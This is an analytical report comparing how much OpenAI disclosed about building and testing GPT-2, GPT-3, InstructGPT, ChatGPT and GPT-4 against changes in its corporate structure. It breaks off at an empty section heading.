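# What OpenAI disclosed about its models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5

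## What can be disclosed about a model, and when OpenAI's structure changed

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company that began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It makes the GPT series of language models and ChatGPT, the chatbot that runs on them. A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Training gradually adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it learns. GPT-2 came out in February 2019 and GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI published something about every main model in between, whether a research paper, a safety document or, in a few cases, the model itself.

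Over those six and a half years, OpenAI came to write less about how it builds its models and more about how it tests them for danger. It also changed from a nonprofit funded by donations to a business in which Microsoft owns more than a quarter of the shares. The change in structure may explain the change in what OpenAI published. But "disclosure" is a vague word and OpenAI's structure changed several times, so both need to be defined before anyone can check for a link.

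### Five kinds of disclosure

Construction details are facts about how a developer made a model, such as its size, its training text and the amount of computation used to train it. The weights are the model's trained parameters. A developer that publishes them (called "open weights") lets anyone download, run and alter the model, while a developer that keeps them private sells access to the model on its own servers. The two kinds of disclosure overlap a little, since someone with the weights can count the parameters and work out the design of the layers, but cannot recover a list of the training data.

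Safety evidence means published results on a model's dangerous abilities, its failures and the safeguards against them. Its value depends partly on timing. A thorough safety document published a month after launch can't help someone decide in the first week whether to rely on the model. The publication gap, used here to measure timing, is the number of days between a model's first release to users outside OpenAI and the publication of its safety document.

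The last kind of disclosure is public rules about what a developer will publish. OpenAI had some from the start. Its founding announcement promised that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" and that it would share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015). *Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) quotes a similar clause from the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, under which it "will seek to open source technology for the public when applicable". An organisation can encourage publication, or seek to open source its technology, and still publish nothing. Neither text names a document or a deadline, and an outsider could only catch OpenAI breaking a rule that named at least one of them.

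The five can move in opposite directions, even within one document. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no further details about "architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method, or similar", most of which the GPT-3 paper had disclosed three years earlier. Yet the report provided more safety evidence than the GPT-3 paper. It included "an extensive system card" that covered disinformation, privacy, cybersecurity and the proliferation of weapons, and described what OpenAI had done to reduce such risks. OpenAI also planned to share further technical details with selected third parties. Such disclosure leaves little public trace, so a count of public documents will miss it.

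Other developers have done the reverse, disclosing more about data than about risks. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) scored ten companies' main models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. GPT-4 met all the indicators on capabilities, but only 20% of those on data and 14% of those on compute. BLOOMZ, an open-weights model from the research collaboration BigScience, met 60% of the data indicators but none of those on risks or mitigations, where GPT-4 met 57% and 60% respectively. Which of the two models is more transparent therefore depends on the kind of information being compared.

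### Technical reports, model cards and system cards

Developers publish most of this in three kinds of document, with different origins and different habits about what goes in.

Computing laboratories have long published technical reports on their own work, under their own names and without journal peer review, so each laboratory decides what to include. A report need not describe the method in enough detail for someone else to repeat the work, though readers used to scientific technical reports may expect it to. OpenAI defined the scope of the GPT-4 report as the model's capabilities, limitations and safety properties, which excludes how the model was built.

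The model card is newer. Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and several colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a short standard document to accompany a trained model. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) says its purpose is to explain what a model is for and how to use it responsibly. A typical card gives the model's intended use, known limits and some test results, and an expert can read it in a few minutes.

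A system card covers both a model and the product built around it, including a chatbot's filters, its monitoring and the tools it can use. These all affect what harm the chatbot can do, and a card about the model alone leaves them out. Sidhpurwala and colleagues credit Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises along the whole path from data through model to product. They compare a model to an engine, which has to be fitted into a car before it can go anywhere.

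Meta and OpenAI use the name "system card" for different things. Meta's cards, 22 of them by the same paper's count, mostly explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show. OpenAI's are safety documents for a release, covering the model and the safeguards around it. They report tests by OpenAI and sometimes by outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which look for risky behaviour in AI systems. No standard fixes the contents, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues complain that this makes cards hard to compare. The existence of a system card is therefore weak evidence of disclosure, since a card may run to five pages or a hundred and may omit how OpenAI built the model.

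### Scoring the construction details

Construction details are the easiest of the five kinds of disclosure to count. The checklist used here is OpenAI's own list of what it declined to reveal about GPT-4. Splitting "architecture (including model size)" and "dataset construction" into two items each gives seven items in total. Each model gets 1 for an item that OpenAI states, 0.5 for one that it states in part and 0 for one that it leaves out, so the total runs from 0 to 7. Only OpenAI's own publications count, so leaks and outsiders' estimates are excluded, even though they may well be accurate.

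| Item | What earns 1 | What earns only 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | The number of parameters in the model | A lower bound, or figures for only some models in a family |
| Layer design | The number, width and type of layers | The family alone, such as "Transformer", the design behind nearly all modern language models |
| Data sources | The named collections of text or images used in training | Broad kinds of data, such as public web pages or licensed text |
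| Number of training tokens | How many tokens the model processed in training | The size of the dataset in gigabytes or documents |
| Training compute | The total number of arithmetic operations | A ratio to another model whose compute OpenAI has stated |
| Hardware | The type of chip, with the number of chips or the hours of use | The type of chip alone |
| Training method | The stages of training and their main settings | The names of the stages alone |

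This scoring is crude. It gives the chip type the same weight as the training data, although a copyright lawyer and a rival engineer would each want to change the weights in different ways. The half marks call for judgement, so a difference of half a point between two models means little. The list also reflects what mattered in 2023, and its seven items do not cover the computation that some later models use after training to reason at length before they answer.

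The seven items can be applied as easily to a paper from 2019 as to a recent one. Bommasani and colleagues use far finer categories, with 32 indicators just for the resources behind a model, but their index starts in 2023, after the GPT-4 report came out. OpenAI's disclosures had begun to change before then.

### Changes of legal form, money and control

In this report, a corporate transition is a dated change in OpenAI's legal form, its main investor or the control of its board. These changes happened at different times, though people tend to treat them as one event ("when OpenAI became a company"). OpenAI has had three legal forms, where a legal form is the kind of organisation that does the work and the terms on which investors can profit from it.

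The first was a plain nonprofit, with donors and no investors. The second was the "capped-profit" company that OpenAI (2019) set up to raise billions of dollars for computing. Investors could earn a return up to a ceiling, which was 100 times their stake in the first round, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge. According to Aprill and colleagues, it did so through a small company, owned by the nonprofit, that managed both the for-profit partnership and a further subsidiary in which Microsoft held a minority stake.

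The third form dates from October 2025, when the board's chair announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that OpenAI had completed a recapitalization. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must pursue a stated mission and consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. The recapitalization also removed the ceilings on returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all holders now own the same ordinary stock: 26% for the nonprofit (now called the OpenAI Foundation), roughly 27% for Microsoft, and the remaining 47% for employees, former employees and other investors. The Foundation still appoints every director of the business, so on paper the largest change of legal form since 2019 did not change who controls it.

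Money and control have also moved while the form stood still. Microsoft's first investment, which OpenAI (2019) announced four months after creating the capped-profit company, came with the role of exclusive cloud provider. When Microsoft put in a much larger sum in 2023, OpenAI (2023) made a point of adding that it "remains a capped-profit company". (One technicality: Domdomegg, in *OpenAI corporate structure*, an annotated chart on Wikimedia Commons, cites a court filing which shows that OpenAI's original partnership became a limited liability company that same month. The new entity sat inside the same capped-profit arrangement, so it does not count here as a change of form.)

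The board crisis of November 2023 changed only who controlled OpenAI. The nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he had not been "consistently candid" with them, according to OpenAI (2023). *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* (Metz, 2023) dates his return to twelve days later. The new board had three members, and Adam D'Angelo was the only director to stay on. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer (Altman and Taylor, *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*).

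| Date | Transition | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2015 | Founding as a nonprofit | Legal form (the starting point) |
| 11 March 2019 | Capped-profit company under the nonprofit's board | Legal form |
| 22 July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion | Money only |
| 23 January 2023 | Microsoft invests several billion dollars more | Money only |
| 17–29 November 2023 | Board dismisses Altman, who returns under a new board | Control only |
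| 28 October 2025 | Recapitalization into a public benefit corporation | Legal form and shareholdings |

OpenAI also mentioned a Microsoft investment in 2021, but gave only the year, which is too vague for comparing dates. A stock market listing would be another transition. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for one in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that Altman has since ruled out a listing in 2026.

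### Two patterns and what would count against them

With a score for each model and a date for each transition, the vague suspicion can be restated as two competing descriptions. The relevant measure is the change in score from each model to the next, in order of release.

In the step pattern, disclosure changes at corporate transitions and stays level between them, so two neighbouring models should have about the same score unless a transition falls between their releases. A change of a full point or more without a transition counts against the pattern. So does a transition without such a change, although a defender of the pattern can always reply that this transition was not an important one. Specifying beforehand which kind of transition matters would prevent that reply.

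GPT-2 appeared less than a month before the capped-profit company, and GPT-5 appeared before the October 2025 recapitalization. If only legal form matters, the score should therefore shift between GPT-2 and GPT-3, stay level through GPT-5, and shift again only in models released after the recapitalization. If Microsoft's money matters instead, the score should shift between GPT-2 and GPT-3 and again after January 2023. The new company and Microsoft's first investment both came between GPT-2 and GPT-3, so a drop there would fit either explanation.

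In the steady pattern, disclosure falls a little with each model, regardless of OpenAI's structure. The drops should be similar in size, and no larger across a change in structure than elsewhere. A long stretch without a drop counts against this pattern, as does a rise of a full point. The pattern is most clearly ruled out if more than half of the total fall occurs between two consecutive models.

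Disclosure may fit neither pattern. OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding details about GPT-4, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models, and neither concerns corporate structure. If disclosure follows competition, it could drop sharply on a date that matches no transition in the table. One pattern could also hold for construction details and the other for safety evidence, with disclosure of safety evidence rising instead of falling, which is a reason to test each kind of disclosure separately.

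A match in dates would be weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI has changed its structure so often. The six months after each transition in the table cover almost 30% of the time between the releases of GPT-2 and GPT-5, and the twelve months after each cover about half. A drop in disclosure on a random date would therefore have a roughly even chance of falling in the year after some corporate change.

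## The papers on GPT-2, GPT-3 and InstructGPT

OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper on 14 February 2019, when it was still a plain nonprofit, so the paper provides a baseline score from before the later changes in structure. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained four models of the same design on a single collection of web pages. The largest, GPT-2, could summarise, answer questions and translate a little without being trained for those tasks.

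### GPT-2: size and data, but almost nothing on compute

A small table in the paper lists the four sizes: 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters, in 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers. It also gives the width of the layers, and the text explains how they differ from those of the original GPT. That earns 1 for parameter count and 1 for layer design. (OpenAI later restated the sizes as 124, 355, 774 and 1,558 million, which makes no difference to the score.)

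The training data was a new collection called WebText. Radford and colleagues gathered links to other sites that Reddit users had posted and kept those with at least 3 karma, Reddit's measure of other users' approval, which left 45 million links. They extracted the text, excluded links from after December 2017, and removed duplicates and all Wikipedia pages, leaving about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes. OpenAI published only a subset of WebText, in May 2019, so outsiders could not check whether a given page was in it, but another laboratory could follow the method and build something similar. I score this 1 for data sources, though a stricter scorer might give 0.5.

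The paper gives much less detail about the training run. Radford and colleagues give the size of WebText but not how many times the model went through it, so the paper scores 0.5 for training tokens. It also scores 0.5 for training method. They state the batch size (how much text the model processed between adjustments) and the length of text it could take in at once, but they omit the number of training steps and describe the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, only as "manually tuned".

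GPT-2 gets 0 for compute and hardware. The closest the paper comes to describing hardware is in the acknowledgements, where the authors thank a list of Google employees for help with "training infrastructure". Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave the missing facts in one sentence, quoted in Willison (2026): 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips ran for 168 hours, at a cost of about $43,000. His statement doesn't count here because it came so late and not from OpenAI. GPT-2's total is 4 out of 7.

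OpenAI described GPT-2, then its best language model, at once but released the weights in stages. It first released only the smallest model and withheld the rest for fear of misuse, according to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper. It released the 355-million-parameter model in May and the 774-million-parameter one in August. The full GPT-2 came out on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019), almost nine months after the announcement. OpenAI created its capped-profit company 25 days after the announcement, so it released all three larger models after that change, and the last two after Microsoft had invested $1 billion. This timing makes it harder to blame the change of legal form for OpenAI's later secrecy.

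### GPT-3: more detail, after the change of legal form

The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), appeared in May 2020, ten months after Microsoft's investment. Brown, Mann and colleagues trained eight models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They list each model's number of layers, width, number of attention heads (the parts of a layer that relate words to one another), batch size and learning rate. The largest model has 96 layers, each 12,288 units wide. Parameter count and layer design each score 1.

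GPT-3 learned from five datasets, and the paper has a table of how much text each contained and how heavily the training drew on it:

| Dataset | Share of training mix | Passes through the dataset | Size in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, after filtering | 60% | 0.44 | 410 billion |
| WebText2 | 22% | 2.9 | 19 billion |
| Books2 | 8% | 0.43 | 55 billion |
| Books1 | 8% | 1.9 | 12 billion |
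| Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 billion |

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, most of them low-quality text. Brown and colleagues explain that they filtered it with a simple classifier, trained to tell unfiltered pages from text they trusted, such as WebText and Wikipedia. The classifier gave each page a score, and they kept the page if a random number drawn for it exceeded 1 minus that score. This kept mostly high-scoring pages and a few low-scoring ones for variety. The paper also gives the setting of the random draw, so a rival could have copied the procedure.

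Brown and colleagues describe Books1 and Books2 only as "two internet-based books corpora", with no titles, publishers or source sites, so nobody could have reproduced them. By contrast, OpenAI had explained how it built WebText. The two book datasets make up about a sixth of the training mix, the part that would most obviously interest authors and publishers. Data sources therefore get 0.5, although the rest of the table is more informative than anything in the GPT-2 paper.

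The GPT-3 paper, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", discloses a mistake in filtering the training data. A model can score well on a test because the questions were in its training text, so OpenAI tried to delete any training passage that shared 13 consecutive words with a test. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. OpenAI found the bug after the model had finished training and judged a second run too expensive. Instead, it removed every question that might have been in the training text and compared GPT-3's score on the remaining questions with its score on the full test. For most tests the difference was negligible. On PIQA and Winograd, GPT-3 did about three points worse on the remaining questions, and the paper marks those results with an asterisk. OpenAI left out the results of five other tests because they overlapped so heavily with the training data.

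The GPT-2 paper also checked for overlap, using runs of eight words, and found that 1% to 6% of the runs in common language-modelling tests appeared in WebText. Neither check earns points, because the seven items cover only how OpenAI built a model. But a reader deciding how far to trust GPT-3's test scores would have learned more from the account of the bug than from the number of attention heads.

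The clearest advance on the GPT-2 paper is in compute. Brown and colleagues print the total and show how they worked it out:

1. For each token, the model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition.
2. Training also requires working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which brings the total to about three times as much, or six operations.
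3. Six operations, times 174.6 billion parameters, times 300 billion tokens, comes to 3.14 × 10²³ operations.

The paper also gives this as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion operations a second. The estimate leaves out attention, a part of the calculation that usually adds less than 10%. The same table has figures for Google's T5 and BERT and Facebook's RoBERTa, but none for GPT-2. Readers couldn't work out GPT-2's figure themselves, because the calculation needs a token count and the GPT-2 paper doesn't give one.

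Training tokens and training compute each score 1. Training method also scores 1, because an appendix gives the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) and its settings, how the learning rate rose and fell, and how the batch size grew. Hardware scores 0.5, because the authors say they used Nvidia's V100 chips "on part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft", but don't say how many. GPT-3's total is 6.

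OpenAI therefore disclosed more about how it built GPT-3 than about how it built GPT-2, even though it had taken on investors and a large corporate partner in between. The two-point rise is inconsistent with a steady decline in disclosure. It is also inconsistent with the new commercial structure immediately making OpenAI more secretive, at least about how it built its models.

The increase in disclosure from GPT-2 to GPT-3 may have little to do with any policy of openness. Brown and colleagues wanted to show that language models improve predictably as they get larger, and they needed compute figures to plot that improvement. Radford and colleagues were writing about what a model can learn without explicit supervision, and they could make their argument without reporting how long training took.

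By the end of 2019, anyone could download GPT-2's weights and examine them, though without knowing what the model had cost to train. OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights. Customers used the model through an API, which let their software send text to OpenAI's servers and get text back, and for a long time they had to join a waiting list first. An outside researcher in 2020 could read a great deal about how OpenAI had made GPT-3 but could not examine the model itself.

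### InstructGPT: a full recipe for the last part of training

GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so if a user told it to write a story, it might produce more instructions instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 further to follow instructions. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Human evaluators preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

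The extra training had three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A separate "reward model" learned from the rankings to give an answer a score that predicts how much people will like it.
3. The model answered about 31,000 further prompts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

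The paper gives the mathematics of the last two stages. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs. For each pair, the reward model's error is −log σ(*a* − *b*), where *a* is its score for the answer that the contractor preferred, *b* is its score for the other, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The error shrinks as *a* − *b* grows.

In the third stage, the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log[π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)]. Here *r* is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and π₀ is the probability that it gave before this stage. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from its earlier version, because it might otherwise learn to produce odd answers that the reward model overrates. OpenAI set the strength of this penalty, β, at 0.02. OpenAI also mixed in some of GPT-3's original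 training text, because without that text the model got worse at several standard tests.

An appendix to the InstructGPT paper adds learning rates, batch sizes and the number of passes through the data. In it, OpenAI explains that it used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every model size because larger ones had been unstable, and acknowledges that it chose one starting point "mostly for historical reasons". The paper clearly scores 1 for training method.

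Ouyang and colleagues also describe the roughly 40 contractors they hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. Any two contractors agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model learned the preferences of this group and of the OpenAI researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, not those of humanity in general. None of the seven items covers this information, although it is probably more useful for understanding how InstructGPT behaves than the width of its layers.

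The other items are harder to score for InstructGPT than for GPT-2 and GPT-3, because InstructGPT is GPT-3 with more training and the paper refers back to Brown and colleagues for the layers and the original data. In this report, a model gets credit for earlier disclosures when OpenAI says which documented model it started from. InstructGPT therefore inherits GPT-3's 1 for layer design, 1 for training tokens, 0.5 for hardware and 0.5 for data, since Books1 and Books2 were still unidentified. The paper gives its own compute figures of 4.9 petaflop/s-days to train the largest model on the contractors' answers and 60 for the largest version with reinforcement learning, which together are less than 2% of what GPT-3 took. The total is again 6, and it would be at least a point lower without the inherited scores.

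Although the scores are equal, what OpenAI disclosed had changed. Ouyang and colleagues published their paper in March 2022, but InstructGPT was built on a large model from 2020. Everything new in the paper concerns the last, cheap part of the training. OpenAI had disclosed nothing new about the expensive first part in almost two years, and by then it had a newer model.

### ChatGPT: a blog post and no paper

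OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT in November with a blog post. According to the post, the company trained the model with the same methods as InstructGPT, except for "slight differences in the data collection setup". Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI combined these with the InstructGPT data. Trainers then ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI used the rankings to fine-tune the model with PPO. Readers of the InstructGPT paper could follow this description, but the post omits the number of conversations, the number of trainers and the training settings. It scores 0.5 for training method and 0.5 for data sources.

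OpenAI disclosed much less about the model underlying ChatGPT. Its post describes it as "a model in the GPT-3.5 series" that finished training in early 2022, at about the time the InstructGPT paper came out. The post doesn't give the model's size, number of layers, token count or compute. AIwire (2022) identified it as text-davinci-003, a model OpenAI sold through its API, but OpenAI doesn't confirm this in the post, and a product name wouldn't reveal how the model was built. OpenAI published no GPT-3.5 paper that could supply the missing details.

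Hardware gets 0 because the post mentions only Microsoft's Azure "supercomputing infrastructure", which identifies the owner of the machines but not the chips. Layer design also gets 0. It could arguably get 0.5, since the T in GPT stands for Transformer, but the name alone barely describes the design. ChatGPT's total is 1.

OpenAI left out most details of how it built ChatGPT when it released it in November 2022, without announcing a decision to do so or giving a reason. That was four months before the GPT-4 report of March 2023, when OpenAI is usually said to have stopped disclosing such details. GPT-3, in 2020, is the last of these models for which OpenAI described the costly first part of training in any detail, though it kept giving details of the later training until March 2022.

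I think ChatGPT should count, because it ran on GPT-3.5, a new base model that OpenAI released to the public without documenting it. OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview" and presented it as a sibling of InstructGPT, so it may have seemed too small a step to need a paper, and laboratories don't write one for every product. That objection holds for the conversational training, which was a variation on published work, but not for the base model. Whether ChatGPT counts determines whether the score fell before or after Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023, which came between ChatGPT and the GPT-4 report.

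### Scores for the first four models

| Item | GPT-2 (February 2019) | GPT-3 (May 2020) | InstructGPT (March 2022) | ChatGPT (November 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer design | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data sources | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Number of training tokens | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Training compute | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hardware | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Training method | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
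| **Total** | **4** | **6** | **6** | **1** |

Several of the half marks could be scored differently. A generous scorer could raise GPT-2 to 4.5 for its training settings, GPT-3 to 6.5 for its data table, and ChatGPT to 2 for InstructGPT's settings and the T in its name. A strict scorer could lower InstructGPT to about 4.5 by not counting any inherited marks. Even if every doubtful mark were decided against the pattern in the table, the score would still rise by 1.5 from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and fall by 2.5 from InstructGPT to ChatGPT.

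ChatGPT scores no higher than any of the other three on any item, so no choice of weights could rank it above them. The earlier rise depends more on weighting the items equally, because GPT-2 scores higher than GPT-3 on data sources. Someone who cared about data more than five times as much as about each of the other items would rank GPT-2 first, as might an author looking for their own books in the training data.

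The items for tokens and compute also overlap. Once OpenAI had stated GPT-3's parameters and tokens, anyone who knew the rule of six operations per parameter per token could work out the compute, so the point for compute partly rewards the same disclosure again. GPT-2 loses on both items for what is largely one omission. Counting tokens and compute as a single item would cut GPT-3's lead over GPT-2 from two points to between one and one and a half, depending on how the marks were merged.

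## The GPT-4 report and what later models reveal about their making

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a 98-page technical report. Unlike with ChatGPT, it announced that it was withholding details of how it had built the model, and it gave two reasons, competition and safety.

### What OpenAI withheld

Two sentences near the start of the GPT-4 report describe how OpenAI made the model. They say GPT-4 is a "Transformer-style" model that learned to predict the next token from public data, such as internet text, and from data OpenAI licensed from others. OpenAI then trained it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of the InstructGPT paper. In the next sentence, OpenAI refuses to disclose further details, and the seven items scored here come from that sentence.

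The report still reveals a little about three of the seven items. GPT-4 gets 0.5 for layer design because the report calls it a Transformer, 0.5 for data sources because it mentions two broad kinds of data, and 0.5 for training method because it names the two training stages, for a total of 1.5. The other four items get 0. OpenAI gives no compute figure and no parameter count, not even a lower bound. It doesn't give the number of training tokens either, though it mentions that most of the training data ends in September 2021. On hardware, it again mentions only Microsoft Azure.

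That score is half a point higher than ChatGPT's, a difference too small to mean anything. Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* calls GPT-4 "the company's most secretive release thus far", but the ChatGPT post had disclosed no more. *OpenAI* (2024), from the Stanford research centre CRFM, checks the GPT-4 report item by item. It gives no credit for data sources, because "publicly available" is too vague, but gives OpenAI credit for describing the training stages.

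The GPT-4 report named only "OpenAI" as its author on the title page, whereas the GPT-3 paper had 31 authors and the InstructGPT paper 20. Several pages of credits at the end listed the staff by team, so readers could still find out who had worked on what. OpenAI later revised the author list, which is why recent papers cite the report as "Achiam et al."

### Exam results

Most of the report's main text describes what GPT-4 can do. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the bottom 10%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 got 86.4% right and GPT-3.5 got 70.0%. OpenAI also included bad results, such as a rating in the bottom 5% on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) credits the report with setting a pattern for the industry by presenting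 benchmark comparisons, safety disclosures and admitted limitations together.

OpenAI also searched the training data for exam questions, using three random 50-character snippets from each question. It then scored GPT-4 on the whole exam and on only the questions without a match, and reported the lower result. The search showed that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, had accidentally got into the training data, so OpenAI left BIG-bench out of the report. This kind of search finds copies but can miss reworded questions, and nobody outside OpenAI could run a better one without the data.

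*ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) makes a related objection, that the exam results are hard to replicate because OpenAI did not release the question sets. It also cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, for evidence that GPT-4 had trained on some of its test questions. In their main example, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before its training data ended and none of ten recent ones. Outsiders could still give GPT-4 other exams. On a university algorithms exam, it got 24 points out of 40, about as many as the average student. This was 3.5 points more than GPT-3.5 got, a clear improvement but much smaller than the jump on the bar exam.

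### Predicting GPT-4 from smaller models

The report's section on prediction comes closest to describing how GPT-4 was engineered. Training a large model costs too much for a developer to make several and keep the best, so it helps to know in advance how good the result will be. OpenAI predicted two properties of GPT-4 from much smaller models trained in the same way.

One was the final loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token at the end of training. OpenAI measured it on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data, and fitted this formula to the smaller models:

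*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

Here *L* is the loss and *C* is the training compute. The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant *c* is the loss that would remain however much compute was used, because even a perfect model could not always predict what a programmer will type next. The smaller models each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results, and it was very accurate.

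The other property was skill at coding, measured on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. For this OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and a different formula:

−E[log(pass rate)] = α*C*⁻ᵏ

The pass rate is the share of the model's attempts at a problem that succeed, E is the average over a group of problems, and α and *k* are positive constants. The logarithm makes progress on hard problems visible, because a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were quite accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

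Readers can't work out GPT-4's compute from the formulas, because OpenAI plots compute on both graphs as a fraction of GPT-4's total. If GPT-4 took *G* operations and a smaller model took a fraction *x* of that, then *C* = *xG*, and the first formula becomes *L* = (*aG*ᵇ)*x*ᵇ + *c*. A reader can estimate *aG*ᵇ from the graph as a single number but can't separate *a* from *G*. A run of 10²⁴ operations and a run of 10²⁶ could produce the same graph.

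Unlike the GPT-4 report, Brown and colleagues' GPT-3 paper printed its fitted curve with the constants, *L* = 2.57 × *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁴⁸, where *L* is loss and *C* is training compute in petaflop/s-days. Anyone could put in GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days and get a loss of about 1.73, or use a larger number to plan a larger model.

The GPT-4 report outlines a method, which is to train a series of small models, fit a curve to their results and extend it. The curve is useful only if the small runs are comparable with the large one. Making them comparable is the hard part, because a learning rate that suits a small model can ruin a large one, and OpenAI did not say how it solved this problem. A rival could usefully learn from the graphs that such prediction was possible, but would have had to work out the rest alone.

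### Sutskever's defence and the objections

The GPT-4 report gives its two reasons for withholding details, competition and safety, in half a sentence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, expanded on them the next day in an interview with The Verge. Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, quotes him as calling both reasons "self evident". Sutskever said that GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to develop and that many companies wanted to do the same. He called safety "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but expected that to change once models could easily cause great harm. He also said that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its research openly in its early years.

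According to its chief scientist, OpenAI withheld the details mainly to protect its lead. Six weeks later, in a clip that appeared as Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), Sutskever similarly conceded that open-source AI keeps power from concentrating in the hands of those who build AI, and that current models were not that capable. But he thought it would be irresponsible to open-source powerful future models.

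Much of this defence, including Sutskever's argument against open-sourcing models, also answers a bigger demand than most critics were making. They wanted facts about the data and the training. Releasing the weights of a very powerful model may be reckless, but it doesn't follow that revealing its number of layers is reckless too.

Critics wanted different facts for different purposes. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the data company Nomic AI, wanted to know what GPT-4 was trained on, because otherwise nobody can tell what biases it has or where not to use it. He told Vincent that he wouldn't trust a self-driving car that had never trained in snow. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Vice that it is hard for scientists to rely on results they "can't verify or replicate". Luccioni also objected that OpenAI had left out the human labour hours and carbon emissions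 behind the model. Estimating those emissions requires figures for compute and hardware. William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, asked how outside researchers were supposed to suggest fixes when the model went wrong.

The complaint about replication is weaker than it sounds. Nobody could have replicated GPT-3 exactly from its paper either, because the paper didn't identify two of the book datasets, and few laboratories could have paid for the attempt. The complaint about bias is stronger. Sutskever saw "merit" in the idea that safeguards improve when more people study a model, and pointed out that OpenAI had given some research institutions access to its systems. Researchers with that access can find a bias by trying many prompts, but they can't trace it to its source in the data or rule out biases they haven't thought to test for.

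Schmidt also suspected a third reason, that it is harder to sue over data nobody can see. Artists were then suing Stability AI, whose image generator had trained on a public dataset in which they could look up their own work. When Vincent asked about this, Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters, which it was keeping mainly from competitors. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data. This doesn't establish that OpenAI was worried about lawsuits.

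### Which details the safety reason covers

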